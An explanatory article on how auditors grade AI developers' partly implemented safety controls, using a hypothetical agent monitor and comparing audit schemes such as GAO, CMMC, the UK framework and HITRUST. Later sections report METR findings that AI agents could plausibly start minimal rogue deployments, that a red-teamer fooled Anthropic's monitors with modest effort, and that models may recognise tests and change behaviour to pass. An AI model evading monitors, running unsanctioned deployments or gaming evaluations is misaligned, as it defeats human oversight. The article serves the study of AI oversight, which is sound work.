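# How audits of AI developers grade safety controls that are only partly in place

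## What does an auditor record about a safety control at an AI company?

An audit of an AI developer is an independent examination of the company's safety and security practices against stated criteria, in which the auditors see evidence that the public does not. Much of their work concerns controls, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, or a committee with the power to stop a release. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines a control more broadly, as any action by managers, the board or others to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its objectives. Auditors have to say whether each control they examine works, falls short or does not exist, and some controls are hard to place in any one of those categories.

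Few full audits of AI developers are public, so most of the vocabulary comes from information security and the auditing of government programmes and company accounts. To see how the terms carry over, suppose a company uses AI agents internally, meaning AI systems that write code, run experiments and change files with little supervision. Its safety policy requires a monitor that scans every action of every internal agent and alerts staff in time to stop harmful actions. The company has a monitor that covers most of the agents and catches most of their harmful actions, but some of its alerts reach staff after the damage is done.

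### The parts of a finding

A finding is an auditor's recorded conclusion that a control meets or falls short of a criterion, together with the evidence. (Internal auditors often keep the word for shortfalls; in the IIA glossary a finding is always a gap.) GAO's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, part of the auditing standards that the US Government Accountability Office publishes, has auditors develop four elements of a finding: criteria, condition, cause and effect. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a training text, adds the auditor's recommendation as a fifth. For the monitor, a complete finding might look like this:

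| Part | What the auditor writes down | The monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The required or desired state | Company policy: the monitor scans all actions of all internal agents and alerts staff in time to intervene |
| Condition | The situation as the auditor found it | Most agents covered, most bad actions caught, some alerts late |
| Cause | Why the condition differs from the criterion | Teams can launch agents without connecting them to the monitor; nobody reads alerts at night |
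| Effect | The actual or potential consequence | An agent could delete data or leak it before anyone steps in |
| Recommendation | What would close the gap | Block unconnected agents from starting; staff the alert desk at all hours |

The auditor's choice of criterion can change the outcome. GAO lets auditors draw criteria from sources including laws, contracts, standards, expected performance and benchmarks. At an AI company, an obvious source is the company's own safety policy, and a modest policy is easy to meet. If this company had promised to monitor only "high-risk" agents, and the unmonitored agents didn't count as high-risk, the auditor would find no shortfall in the same coverage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes how audits of the most capable ("frontier") AI developers should work. To limit this problem, it recommends that auditors compare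 a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice as well as with the company's own policies, and that they be free to define criteria themselves.

Graduate School USA defines the condition as the extent to which the company meets the criteria, so an auditor can write "most agents" instead of only yes or no. The cause matters because the recommendation is based on it. If the monitor misses some agents because nobody keeps a list of agents, connecting the ones the auditor found won't prevent it from missing agents added later.

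### Design, implementation and operation

People use the word "effective" in at least three senses, which auditors call design, implementation and operating effectiveness. Design is whether the control would do its job if everyone ran it as intended. Implementation is whether it is in place, and operating effectiveness is whether it has worked consistently over the period under review.

GAO's *Conducting the Engagement*, the part of the US government standards on planning and carrying out performance audits, sets a separate test for each question. For design, the auditor determines whether the control, alone or combined with others, can achieve its objective and address the risk. For implementation, the auditor checks that the control exists and that the organisation has put it into operation. Operating effectiveness takes more work to test, because the auditor has to determine whether the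 control ran at the relevant times, how consistently it ran, and who or what ran it.

GAO's *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness* gives the example of a government agency's policy for estimating costs. The design is deficient if the policy leaves out the analysis of risk and uncertainty. The implementation is deficient if the policy is sound but the agency never communicates it to the offices that should follow it. The operation is deficient if the policy is in place but the agency has no trained staff to do the analysis.

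The order of the questions matters because GAO holds that a badly designed control cannot count as effectively implemented, and that a control cannot operate effectively unless its design and implementation are both sound. Depending on the purpose of the audit, GAO allows auditors to assess design alone, design and implementation, or all three. "The auditors found no deficiency in the monitor" could therefore mean that they read its specification but did not check its logs.

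An auditor needs more facts than the bare description gives to sort the monitor's faults under these headings. If the specification covers all agents but engineers have yet to connect some of them, the gap in coverage is an implementation deficiency. If the specification never mentioned agents run by contractors, the same gap is a design deficiency. Late alerts can be a fault of design or of operation. If the system sends alerts to a queue that staff read each morning, some responses will be too late however diligent the staff are, so the design is at fault. If it pages an engineer at once and the engineer does not answer, the fault is in operation. Missed bad actions are harder to place, because a detector of this kind will probably always miss some, and if the policy sets no tolerable miss rate, the auditor has to choose one.

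Other audit traditions divide the questions differently. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of US companies' controls over financial reporting, has only two categories of deficiency, design and operation. ItCounts a necessary control that is missing altogether as a design deficiency, as does GAO. Newcomers may therefore take "design deficiency" to mean a flawed monitor when the company has no monitor at all. In information security, the *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), directs assessors to determine whether controls are implemented correctly, operating as intended and producing the desired outcome. The last test could catch a monitor that is installed correctly and runs to specification but still lets harmful actions through.

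### Three truthful labels for one monitor

With those distinctions in hand, an honest assessor could call the monitor effective, deficient or partly in place.

The argument for calling the control "effective" is that it catches most bad actions by the agents it covers. The PCAOB accepts that a control can count as effective even with some deviations, because no system of controls gives absolute assurance. An assessor could honestly use the word if they looked only at connected agents and their criterion allowed for some misses and delays.

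An auditor could just as defensibly grade the control "deficient". GAO defines a deficiency as a control whose design, implementation or operation does not allow staff to achieve the control's objective and address the related risk. The objective here was to see every action an agent takes and intervene before harm occurs, and the company cannot do this at all for some agents.

"Partly in place" describes a control's implementation status. It means that the company has put in only some of the control's required parts, or has applied the control to only some of the systems it should cover. This status records that some agents lack the monitor, but not that the monitor misses actions or sends alerts late. It is also easy to confuse with "partially effective", which the IIA's 2025 practice guide *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services* lists as a possible conclusion. A monitor that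 runs on every agent but spots only half of the bad actions is fully in place and partially effective. If an excellent monitor runs on only half of the agents, it is partly in place, and whether to call it partially effective depends on whether the assessor is judging the monitor or the company's protection as a whole.

The label alone is a poor summary, because a reader also needs to know the criterion, which agents the auditor examined and what period the tests covered.

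Severity is how serious a gap is, judged by the likelihood and size of the harm it could allow. A gap can be severe before any harm has happened. The PCAOB makes the same point about accounting errors, requiring only a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail. Residual risk is the risk that remains with all the current controls in place. A compensating control, which is a different control that reduces the same risk, can therefore reduce residual risk while the gap in the monitor stays open. For example, permissions can keep unmonitored agents away from important systems.

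### Audits, model evaluations and scorecards

Outsiders examine AI developers in several ways, and the evidence open to them limits what they can say about the monitor.

An audit draws on non-public evidence. Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI auditing includes deep, secure access to such information, as well as checking companies' claims and comparing their practices with standards. The depth of access varies between engagements. The PCAOB ranks tests of a control by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce, from weakest to strongest, as inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again. Inquiry alone is not enough to call a control effective.

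For the monitor, inquiry means asking the team that runs it, and observation means watching someone handle an alert. Inspection would include comparing the company's list of running agents with the monitor's logs, which is the step most likely to reveal agents missing from the logs. The auditor could then run recorded actions through the monitor to see whether it flags the right ones. Financial auditors also use a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its origin to the company's books. Here the auditor would follow one agent action from the command to the alert to the person who responds. A year without known incidents is weak evidence by comparison. The PCAOB does not let auditors infer from an absence of errors that a control works, and the same caution should apply at an AI company.

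NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the usual method of model evaluation, in which researchers give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to find out what it can do or whether it misbehaves. Outside assessors may also check whether safeguards function as intended or try to get around them, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. To test the monitor, they could have an agent attempt sabotage in a test environment and count the attempts that the monitor flags. The count would be direct evidence of how well the monitor detects sabotage, but almost no evidence of which agents lack a monitor in daily use or whether anyone answers alerts during the night.

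Even for detection, the test result may not carry over to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of gap as a reason for "system-level audits", which examine the technical and organisational systems around a model in live production. An auditor working at that level would check whether the logs capture the relevant interactions.

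In a scorecard, outsiders grade companies against one another, usually using only public evidence such as published policies, the reports that accompany new models, and statements to the press. Brundage and colleagues observed in January 2026 that most third-party assessments relied on public information and publicly accessible products. They called this work valuable but insufficient, because public material rarely includes the exact test conditions or shows whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

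Organizations often use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. NPR counts reviews of a company's safety protocols as evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum counts reviews of developers' internal documentation as "third-party assessments", but its report doesn't cover broader AI auditing. Readers can judge the strength of a conclusion better by the evidence the examiners saw than by what the examiners called their work.

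### When a missing document looks like a missing control

If a company publishes nothing about its monitor, outsiders compiling a scorecard find no evidence of monitoring and give a low mark or none, just as they would if the company had no monitor. Some of this silence is justified. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential, and a published account of what a monitor looks for could help someone evade it. A scorecard can also give too high a mark, because a company can publish a good monitoring policy that its engineers have barely begun to carry out. An outside reader can't tell from the policy how much of the work is done, so as evidence it is closer to an answer to an inquiry than to a test.

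Auditors with inside access can usually tell a missing monitor from an undocumented one, because they can ask to see it running. The PCAOB says that at smaller companies with few formal records, inquiry combined with observation, less formal documents or re-performance may provide enough evidence. However, documentation can be part of the criterion. GAO's cost-estimating example treats the lack of a documented process as a design deficiency in itself. "No documented monitoring procedure" in an audit report may therefore refer to a working monitor that nobody has written down, and readers have to check the condition, the second part of the finding, to find out. They can't do this with a scorecard that records only the absence of a public document.

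### Who examines AI developers in late 2026

Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, according to an estimate that Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, gave NPR in late September 2026. They include METR, which evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found that outside assurance was still largely confined to narrow technical claims of this sort and security certifications, with little sign that it reached company-wide controls. That may be starting to change. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership that will give evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture employee-like access inside the company, though Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic that involves promoting Anthropic's tools to other companies.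 METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. SecureBio had only four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, whereas a voluntary standard for evaluators puts the time often necessary at 20 or more. At the end of September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers engage outside evaluators but does not require it.

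## How do established audit systems score a control that is partly in place?

An auditor who finds that the monitor covers only some agents still has to grade it. Information security already has several systems for grading partial controls, and each follows one of three rules. A no-credit rule treats an unfinished control the same as a missing one. A conditional rule gives an intermediate grade only if the unfinished control meets a minimum written in advance. A proportional rule gives more credit as the organisation completes more of the control.

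### No credit until the control is complete

Assessors using SP 800-53A, NIST's (2022) manual for assessing security controls, work from determination statements, which are checkable claims derived from each control. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5*, an outside summary of the manual, they must judge each statement either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", with no grade in between.

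Splitting the control into statements preserves some detail. For the monitor, the statements might be that every agent sends it their actions, that it scans all the actions it receives, and that alerts arrive in time for staff to step in. An assessor could mark the scanning statement "satisfied" and the other two "other than satisfied". Readers of the full record would then know which parts were missing, but readers who saw only a verdict on the whole control would not.

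The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) assigns points to this kind of judgement. The US Department of Defense uses it to check that contractors protect "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as some engineering drawings. Level 2, the middle of three levels, has 110 requirements, all taken from a NIST publication. *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), allows three findings: "met", "not met" and "not applicable".

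A requirement is "met" only if the evidence satisfies every applicable objective, and drafts and unapproved policies don't count as evidence. If one objective fails, the whole requirement is "not met", and the assessor has to write down why. "Not applicable" counts the same as "met", so a contractor with no publicly accessible systems isn't marked down under the requirement to keep such systems separate.

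A contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it does not meet. It loses five if ignoring the requirement could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of the protected information, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if the effect would be limited or indirect. By a count of the requirements in the regulation, 42 are worth five points, 14 are worth three and 51 are worth one. Two more are worth either three or five, depending on how far the contractor has got in meeting them. The last requirement, a written security plan, has no point value because the assessor cannot complete the assessment without it. A contractor that had only the plan would lose 313 points and score -203, the minimum listed in *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*, a briefing from the Department of Defense's chief information officer.

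The department fixed these deductions in advance, so they do not shrink when the gap is small. A contractor that meets a five-point requirement on 95 of its 100 computers loses the same five points as a contractor that meets it on none. One argument for this rule is that an attacker may go straight for the five computers the contractor missed. A strict rule also leaves contractors and assessors less to argue about. However, the score shows almost nothing about a contractor's progress toward meeting a requirement.

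CMMC allows some imperfect controls to count as "met". A contractor can describe a lasting exception in its security plan, along with any measures that limit the risk. An old factory machine that can't run modern security software might qualify. The department's chief information officer can also rule that an alternative measure, known as a compensating control, is equally effective. The requirement then counts as "met" as long as nothing in the environment has changed.

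Temporary deficiencies also count as "met" if the contractor has a plan for correcting them and can show progress. This seems to conflict with another clause, which says that a requirement the contractor has not implemented is "not met" even if a plan covers it. The two clauses are consistent if a temporary deficiency is a fault in a control that already exists. A monitor that is down for a week of repairs would then qualify, but one that engineers are still connecting to agents for the first time would not.

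### Why CMMC gives partial credit for two requirements

The first exception to the no-credit rule is multi-factor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity with more than a password. Contractors typically introduce it first for remote users and for "privileged" users, who have special powers over the system. These users are few and their accounts are more critical. A contractor that has covered both groups but not its general users loses three points instead of five. According to the DoD CIO briefing, a contractor that has covered its general users but not the remote and privileged ones loses all five, even though it may have covered far more people.

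The other exception is encryption. Contractors must protect the information with encryption validated under FIPS, a US federal standard. A contractor loses three points if its encryption is not validated and five if it uses no encryption.

The reason given in the eCFR text is that these two requirements "can be partially effective even if not completely or properly implemented". The same must be true of many of the other 108, since protection against malicious software on 95 of 100 computers does some good. These two may be treated differently because each has a halfway point that contractors commonly reach and that an assessor can recognise without estimating a percentage. The assessor can check whether the critical users have multi-factor authentication and whether the encryption has its certificate. This explanation fits the details, but the department does not give it.

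The two halfway points are also different kinds of shortfall. Multi-factor authentication that covers only some users is partly in place. Unvalidated encryption may cover every file, but the contractor lacks proof that it is good enough. CMMC calls both "partially effective", and loose usage like this makes grades hard to compare between schemes.

### One score worked through

Suppose an assessor finds that a contractor meets 103 of the 110 requirements. The other seven cost it 15 points:

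| Requirement | What the assessor finds | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | In use for remote and privileged users only | 3 |
| Encryption | In use, but without validation | 3 |
| One five-point requirement | In place on 95 of 100 computers | 5 |
| Four one-point requirements | Not in place | 4 |

The score is 110 − 15 = 95. If the contractor removed the five-point control from the other 95 computers, the score would still be 95. If it switched off multi-factor authentication and encryption completely, it would lose two more points for each, bringing the score to 91. Either change would make the contractor much easier to attack, but a reader who saw only the total would notice little or no difference.

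### Conditional credit in the UK framework

The UK's Cyber Assessment Framework has two grades for every outcome it covers, "achieved" and "not achieved", and a third, "partially achieved", for some of them. For each outcome, such as the protection of stored data, the National Cyber Security Centre has written lists of "indicators of good practice" that describe what an assessor would typically see at an organisation with each grade. Government organisations use the framework to assess themselves under a process called GovAssure, and reviewers then look at their answers.

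Under UK Government guidance, an organisation should mark an outcome "not achieved" if even one of the "not achieved" indicators describes the organisation. To claim "partially achieved" or "achieved", it must meet every indicator on that grade's list, apart from any that do not apply. Under the guidance, partial achievement should also be delivering "specific worthwhile cyber security benefits".

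For stored data, one "not achieved" indicator is that the organisation knows little or nothing about where its important data is. The matching "partially achieved" indicator is that the organisation keeps only necessary copies of that data, and that anything it sends to a less secure system has limited detail or is read-only. An organisation could encrypt most of its data and still get "not achieved" if it had lost track of the rest. This outcome alone has eight such groups of indicators, so reaching the middle grade takes a fair amount of work.

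This makes "partially achieved" much more informative than a label for any partial progress, because a reader can look up the list and see what the organisation must already have in place. Requiring specific benefits should also stop an organisation from earning the grade with only a policy document and a pilot project, although someone still has to judge which benefits are worthwhile.

The rule leaves some room for judgement. The same guidance says one "not achieved" indicator is "normally" enough for the lowest grade, but accepts that an organisation may have compensating controls that would otherwise earn it a higher one. The organisation explains these controls in its comments for reviewers to consider. Two organisations with the same gap could therefore get different grades, with the reason given only in the comments.

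### Proportional credit and maturity levels

In its guide for assessors, HITRUST (2020), a US organisation that runs a security certification programme, criticises grading controls only on whether they are in place as "very binary". It says that models with a category for partial implementation are arguably more useful but still give an inadequate view of risk. Neither approach shows whether a control that works today will still work next month.

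HITRUST's alternative is to judge each control at five levels of maturity, which it adapted from a NIST review method. The first two levels are about written rules and instructions, and roughly correspond to the design of the control. The other three are about whether it works and keeps working. The monitor might come out like this:

| Level | What full credit takes | The monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Approved, current rules that cover every part of the control and every system in scope | Complete: the policy covers all agents |
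| Procedure | Written instructions on who does what, where, when and how | Partial: no instructions for alerts at night |
| Implemented | The control is in place consistently wherever it applies, and initial tests show that it works | Partial: some agents unconnected, some alerts late |
| Measured | Tests or metrics frequent enough to guide decisions about risk | Little: nobody tracks how many agents the monitor covers |
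| Managed | Staff trace the causes of problems in the metrics and correct them | None |

An assessor scores each level separately and gives partial credit for a partial result. The overall score depends on these results and on the weight of each level. The company therefore gets some credit for the parts it has finished, but loses credit for faults that a simple count of connected agents would miss. HITRUST warns that a test done once a year for an audit will probably not satisfy the "measured" level for many controls. Its example of better practice is a console that shows, almost in real time, how many devices have the latest antivirus software. A similar display of how many agents were running and how many were monitored would have shown this company its gap before the audit.

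ISO/IEC 33020, an international standard for rating how capable an organisation's processes are, uses a simpler scale of four bands, each covering a range of percentages: not achieved, partially achieved, largely achieved and fully achieved. Two of the four describe unfinished work, so an assessor can distinguish a process that has barely started from one that is nearly complete. Assessors cannot make this distinction under the UK framework because it has only one middle grade.

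A weakness of proportional scoring is that it can give points for paperwork. A company with an excellent monitoring policy and detailed procedures but no monitor would get full marks at two of HITRUST's five levels. HITRUST could reply that a control without clear rules and instructions is unlikely to last, and that the scores at the other three levels would reveal the missing monitor. That reply is less convincing when the reader sees only the total instead of all five results.

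HITRUST also claims that mature controls are less likely to fail. It cites research by Forrester Consulting in which the organisations with the most mature identity and access management had about half as many breaches as the least mature. Those organisations probably differed in other ways, such as size and budget, and HITRUST has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The figure supports the idea that maturity is worth measuring, but it is far too weak to support the guide's claim that this is the only legitimate way to measure an organisation's information risk.

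### The monitor under each rule

None of these schemes requires monitoring of AI agents, so comparing them takes a few assumptions. We assume the company runs 100 agents, 20 of which can reach sensitive systems, such as the storage for its unreleased models. For the no-credit rule, we also assume the monitor is a five-point requirement.

For the conditional rule, an auditor has written indicators on the UK pattern. The outcome is "not achieved" if any of the 20 agents with sensitive access runs without the monitor. It is "partially achieved" if the monitor covers all 20 and staff get those agents' alerts in time to intervene. "Achieved" means the same for all 100. The proportional rule simply counts the share of agents covered. If every alert arrives in time, the results are:

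| What the company has | No credit | Conditional | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | Not met, 5 points lost | Not achieved | 0% |
| Monitor on the 80 agents without sensitive access | Not met, 5 points lost | Not achieved | 80% |
| Monitor on 80 agents, including all 20 with sensitive access | Not met, 5 points lost | Partially achieved | 80% |
| Monitor on all 100 agents | Met | Achieved | 100% |

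The no-credit rule gives three very different companies the same result. The proportional rule gives the company with no monitor a different score from the others, but it gives 80% both to a company that monitors its most dangerous agents and to one that monitors all but those. Only the conditional rule scores those two differently, which is possible only because the auditor decided beforehand which agents mattered most. CMMC treats multi-factor authentication the same way, with remote and privileged users in place of the 20 agents.

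Under the no-credit rule, late alerts do not affect the score of a company that has already failed on coverage, because it cannot lose the five points twice. The company also gains no points by fixing the alerts until it has connected every agent. Under the conditional rule, late alerts from any of the 20 sensitive agents would remove the "partially achieved" grade. A proportional count of agents would not reflect late alerts unless the assessor scored response times separately, as HITRUST's levels would allow.

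The percentage also depends on what the assessor counts. The company's policy covers every action of every agent. If the 20 unconnected agents perform 60% of all actions, an assessor could truthfully report that the monitor covers 80% of the agents or 40% of the actions.

A conditional rule looks like the best fit for a control like this one, provided that people can agree on the indicators, which may be difficult. Security specialists have long experience of which user accounts attackers want, but AI developers have had a few years at most to learn which agents could do the most damage, and their answers may change with each new model.

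### Tracking what is left to finish

A grade describes the control on the day of the assessment, so audit systems need a separate way to record what the organisation will do next, and some use a status for this. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, has one status for "partially implemented" controls and another for "planned" ones, but neither shows when the work will be finished. A monitor on only 80 of a developer's agents would be partially implemented, and a monitor that exists only in next quarter's budget would be planned.

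Auditors rely on a remediation plan, which is a dated commitment to close a gap, with an owner and a check that the work is done. US government schemes call it a plan of action and milestones. In CMMC, every "not met" requirement must have one, but writing the plan does not recover any points. The plan can still lead to a "conditional" status for the contractor. Under the final contracting rule, the Pentagon can award a contract to a company with this status (Federal Register, 2025).

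CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, a copy of the federal regulation, lists the conditions for Level 2. The score must be at least 80% of the number of requirements, or 88 points out of 110. The plan of action may contain only one-point gaps, except for encryption that is in use but not validated. Six requirements can never go on the plan of action, including having a security plan, escorting visitors and keeping physical access logs.

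The contractor with 95 points therefore scores high enough for conditional status but doesn't qualify, because neither its five-point gap nor its unfinished multi-factor authentication, for which it lost three points, can go on the plan. If it fixes both, its score rises to 103. It can then get conditional status with the encryption and the four small gaps on its plan, as long as none of the four is on the excluded list.

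Under these conditions, a contractor can be allowed to proceed with a lower score than one that is not. A contractor whose only fault is that general users lack multi-factor authentication has 107 points but no status. Another contractor with unvalidated encryption and 19 one-point gaps has 88 points and can win a contract. The department evidently prefers twenty gaps that it considers tolerable for a few months to a single gap that it does not, which may be sensible.

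Conditional status lasts at most 180 days. Within that time, the contractor must close every requirement on its plan and complete a closeout assessment, which covers only those requirements. Otherwise, the status expires. Contractors that assessed themselves also do their own closeout assessment, while those with an outside certification need an accredited outside assessor to do it.

CMMC's other two levels have stricter rules for unfinished work. At Level 1, a contractor must meet every requirement and cannot use a plan to finish some later. Level 3 adds 24 requirements worth one point each, and a contractor can attempt it only after meeting all of Level 2. Conditional status at Level 3 requires meeting at least 20 of the 24, including seven that cannot be left for later, such as having a security operations centre and an incident response team.

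### When contractors score themselves

For now, contractors do most of this scoring themselves. The Pentagon began to phase in CMMC in November 2025 and planned a second phase, starting on 10 November 2026, that would make outside assessments widespread. It suspended that phase on 13 July 2026. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reports that smaller suppliers had complained of costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for an assessor. An acquisition memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside assessments from contracts. The pause was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

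The scoring method remains in use because contractors must still assess themselves and post their scores, as Skadden's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports the government's estimate that outside certification costs a small business $593,800, compared with about $388,600 for a self-assessment, so most of the expense remains even without an outside assessor.

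In September, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave another reason for reform. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, describing compliance as a check at a single point in time. HITRUST's complaint about binary grading is similar. A contractor can truthfully report 110 points in March, and if a control is broken by June, nobody will recalculate the score.

Self-assessment also means that a strict rule works only if contractors apply it strictly. The main safeguard is the threat of legal action. In November 2026 two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had claimed payment while knowing they fell short of their security obligations. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) lists the alleged failings, including controls the companies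 had not fully implemented, missing security plans, corrective plans they had not carried out and inaccurate assessments. The government did not allege any specific cyberattack or data breach. The settlement shows that an inflated grade for an unfinished control can be expensive even if no harm follows, though it is not a finding of guilt.

AI developers rarely face comparable contractual requirements when they report on their own safety controls. If a company calls its monitor "largely implemented" in a voluntary report, there may be no contract that defines the phrase and no customer entitled to the missing part.

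### What auditors of AI model providers have to work with

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for cloud security, publishes the closest thing to a security audit manual for AI developers, the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (June 2026). The guidelines cover companies that develop, train and distribute AI models, and list what the auditor should verify for each control. For secure development, for instance, the auditor obtains a complete inventory of the models that the company built or changed during the audit period and compares it with the training job logs to see whether any are missing. The same method would find agents that had never been connected to a monitor.

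The chapters on audit and application security set no scale for the results, whether points, percentage bands or an equivalent of "partially achieved". The introduction tells auditors to use professional judgement and adapt the procedures. Two auditors could follow the same list at the same company and agree that the monitor covers 80 of 100 agents, yet one could report "not met" and the other "largely achieved".

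The guidelines are firmer about what should happen after the audit. The auditor checks that each corrective plan corresponds to a finding, that the company deals with high-risk problems first, and that accountable people such as risk officers have approved the plan. After the company fixes a model, the auditor verifies that the company retested it, including against deliberate attacks where relevant. The auditor should also check whether independent auditors confirmed that earlier faults were fixed, which is stricter than CMMC's check on contractors that assess themselves.

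However, the remediation guidance sets no minimum score or fixed closing date. A CMMC contractor with a gap on its plan has 180 days to close the gap before losing its status. An AI developer could keep the last 20 agents on a corrective plan for much longer and still satisfy the auditor's list, as long as it ranked the risk, got the plan approved and kept reporting its progress.

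## What do reviewers with inside access report?

Outside reviewers who have seen non-public material at AI companies have tended to write their conclusions in prose rather than choose a grade from a scale like those used in information security. A scale exists for this kind of work, but it measures how confident the reviewers are, and readers could easily mistake it for a grade for the company.

### Four levels of confidence

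Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, auditors get more access, spend more time and take less on trust. For the company whose monitor covers 80 of its 100 agents, the levels might work like this:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could establish about the monitor | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Company documents describe a monitor for all agents | Practice that differs from the documents |
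| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; samples of logs, records of decisions and past incidents, interviews across departments | Some agents in the sampled logs never reached the monitor | Agents outside the sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine any system | How many agents the monitor covers, tracked as the number changes | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' own monitoring |
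| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, inspections at short notice | The same, including agents that the company tried to hide | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, given some investment, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027. They estimated that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000–$600,000 and that AAL-3 or AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year, but they called these figures very uncertain.

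None of this measures the quality of a control. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. An AAL-3 audit of the company with 20 unmonitored agents would not improve its monitor, but would only make readers surer about the gap. A rival with 50 unmonitored agents might get an AAL-1 audit in which the auditors report seeing no sign of a problem.

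The confusion is likely because Brundage and colleagues mostly illustrate the levels with findings that favour the company. They explain that audits are collaborative and companies can fix problems before the auditors publish. This especially affects how half-built controls are reported. If the company connects its last 20 agents to the monitor during the audit, the published finding may describe a complete monitor, and readers may never learn that it was incomplete when the auditors arrived.

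They consider METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models an early example of AAL-1. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft critique of it by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests of a model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 was below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. The public could see none of this in full. But because Anthropic had produced all of it, METR was checking the company's reasoning more than whether its controls ran.

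### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published a much broader assessment, the Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information such as how they used those models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

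METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

These conclusions are about what could go wrong with all the existing controls in place. METR's summary doesn't grade any company or control. The closest it comes is saying that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but were "of variable quality" and that someone could disable or fool them. Readers can't tell which of the four companies had the better monitors. METR also wrote a private report for each company, and each company could approve which of its non-public evidence was published, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier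 Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. Any company-by-company comparison may have stayed in those private reports.

The evidence on monitoring also differed between companies. METR relied partly on what the companies told it about their own systems, and its summary describes hands-on testing only at Anthropic. A single sentence about "real monitoring systems" therefore has much firmer support for Anthropic than for the other three companies.

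METR's two accounts of the Anthropic test leave quite different impressions. In March, METR (2026) wrote that a staff member, David Rein, had spent three weeks red-teaming (deliberately attacking) a subset of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. He found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had patched some of them, and none severely undermined the major claims in its latest sabotage report. In the progress report, METR wrote that its researcher had disabled or fooled the monitors "with modest effort" while acting in place of an AI model. It added that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming, so current models would find it very hard to do the same.

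Both accounts can be true because they use different criteria. In March, METR compared what it found with Anthropic's claims. In the later account, it asked first whether the monitors could stop a skilled human and then whether they could stop a current model. An auditor who had to pick one grade could call the same monitors deficient based on the human or effective based on the model. The grade based on the model would also go out of date as models improved, even if the monitors stayed the same.

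METR said the project showed that assessments of whole companies could happen periodically instead of at each model release. In a video recorded in mid-May, the podcast host Robert Wiblin said a second round of stress tests would begin within a few months. A fixed scale would be most useful for repeated assessments like these. If METR wrote "variable quality" in one report and "mixed performance" in the next, readers couldn't tell whether the monitors had improved.

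### Prose that comes close to a partial grade

Reviewers sometimes report results close to "partially achieved". In October 2025, METR (2025) looked back at its advice to OpenAI on safety tests for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. METR had made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR judged that OpenAI had "at least partially addressed" each of the six most urgent.

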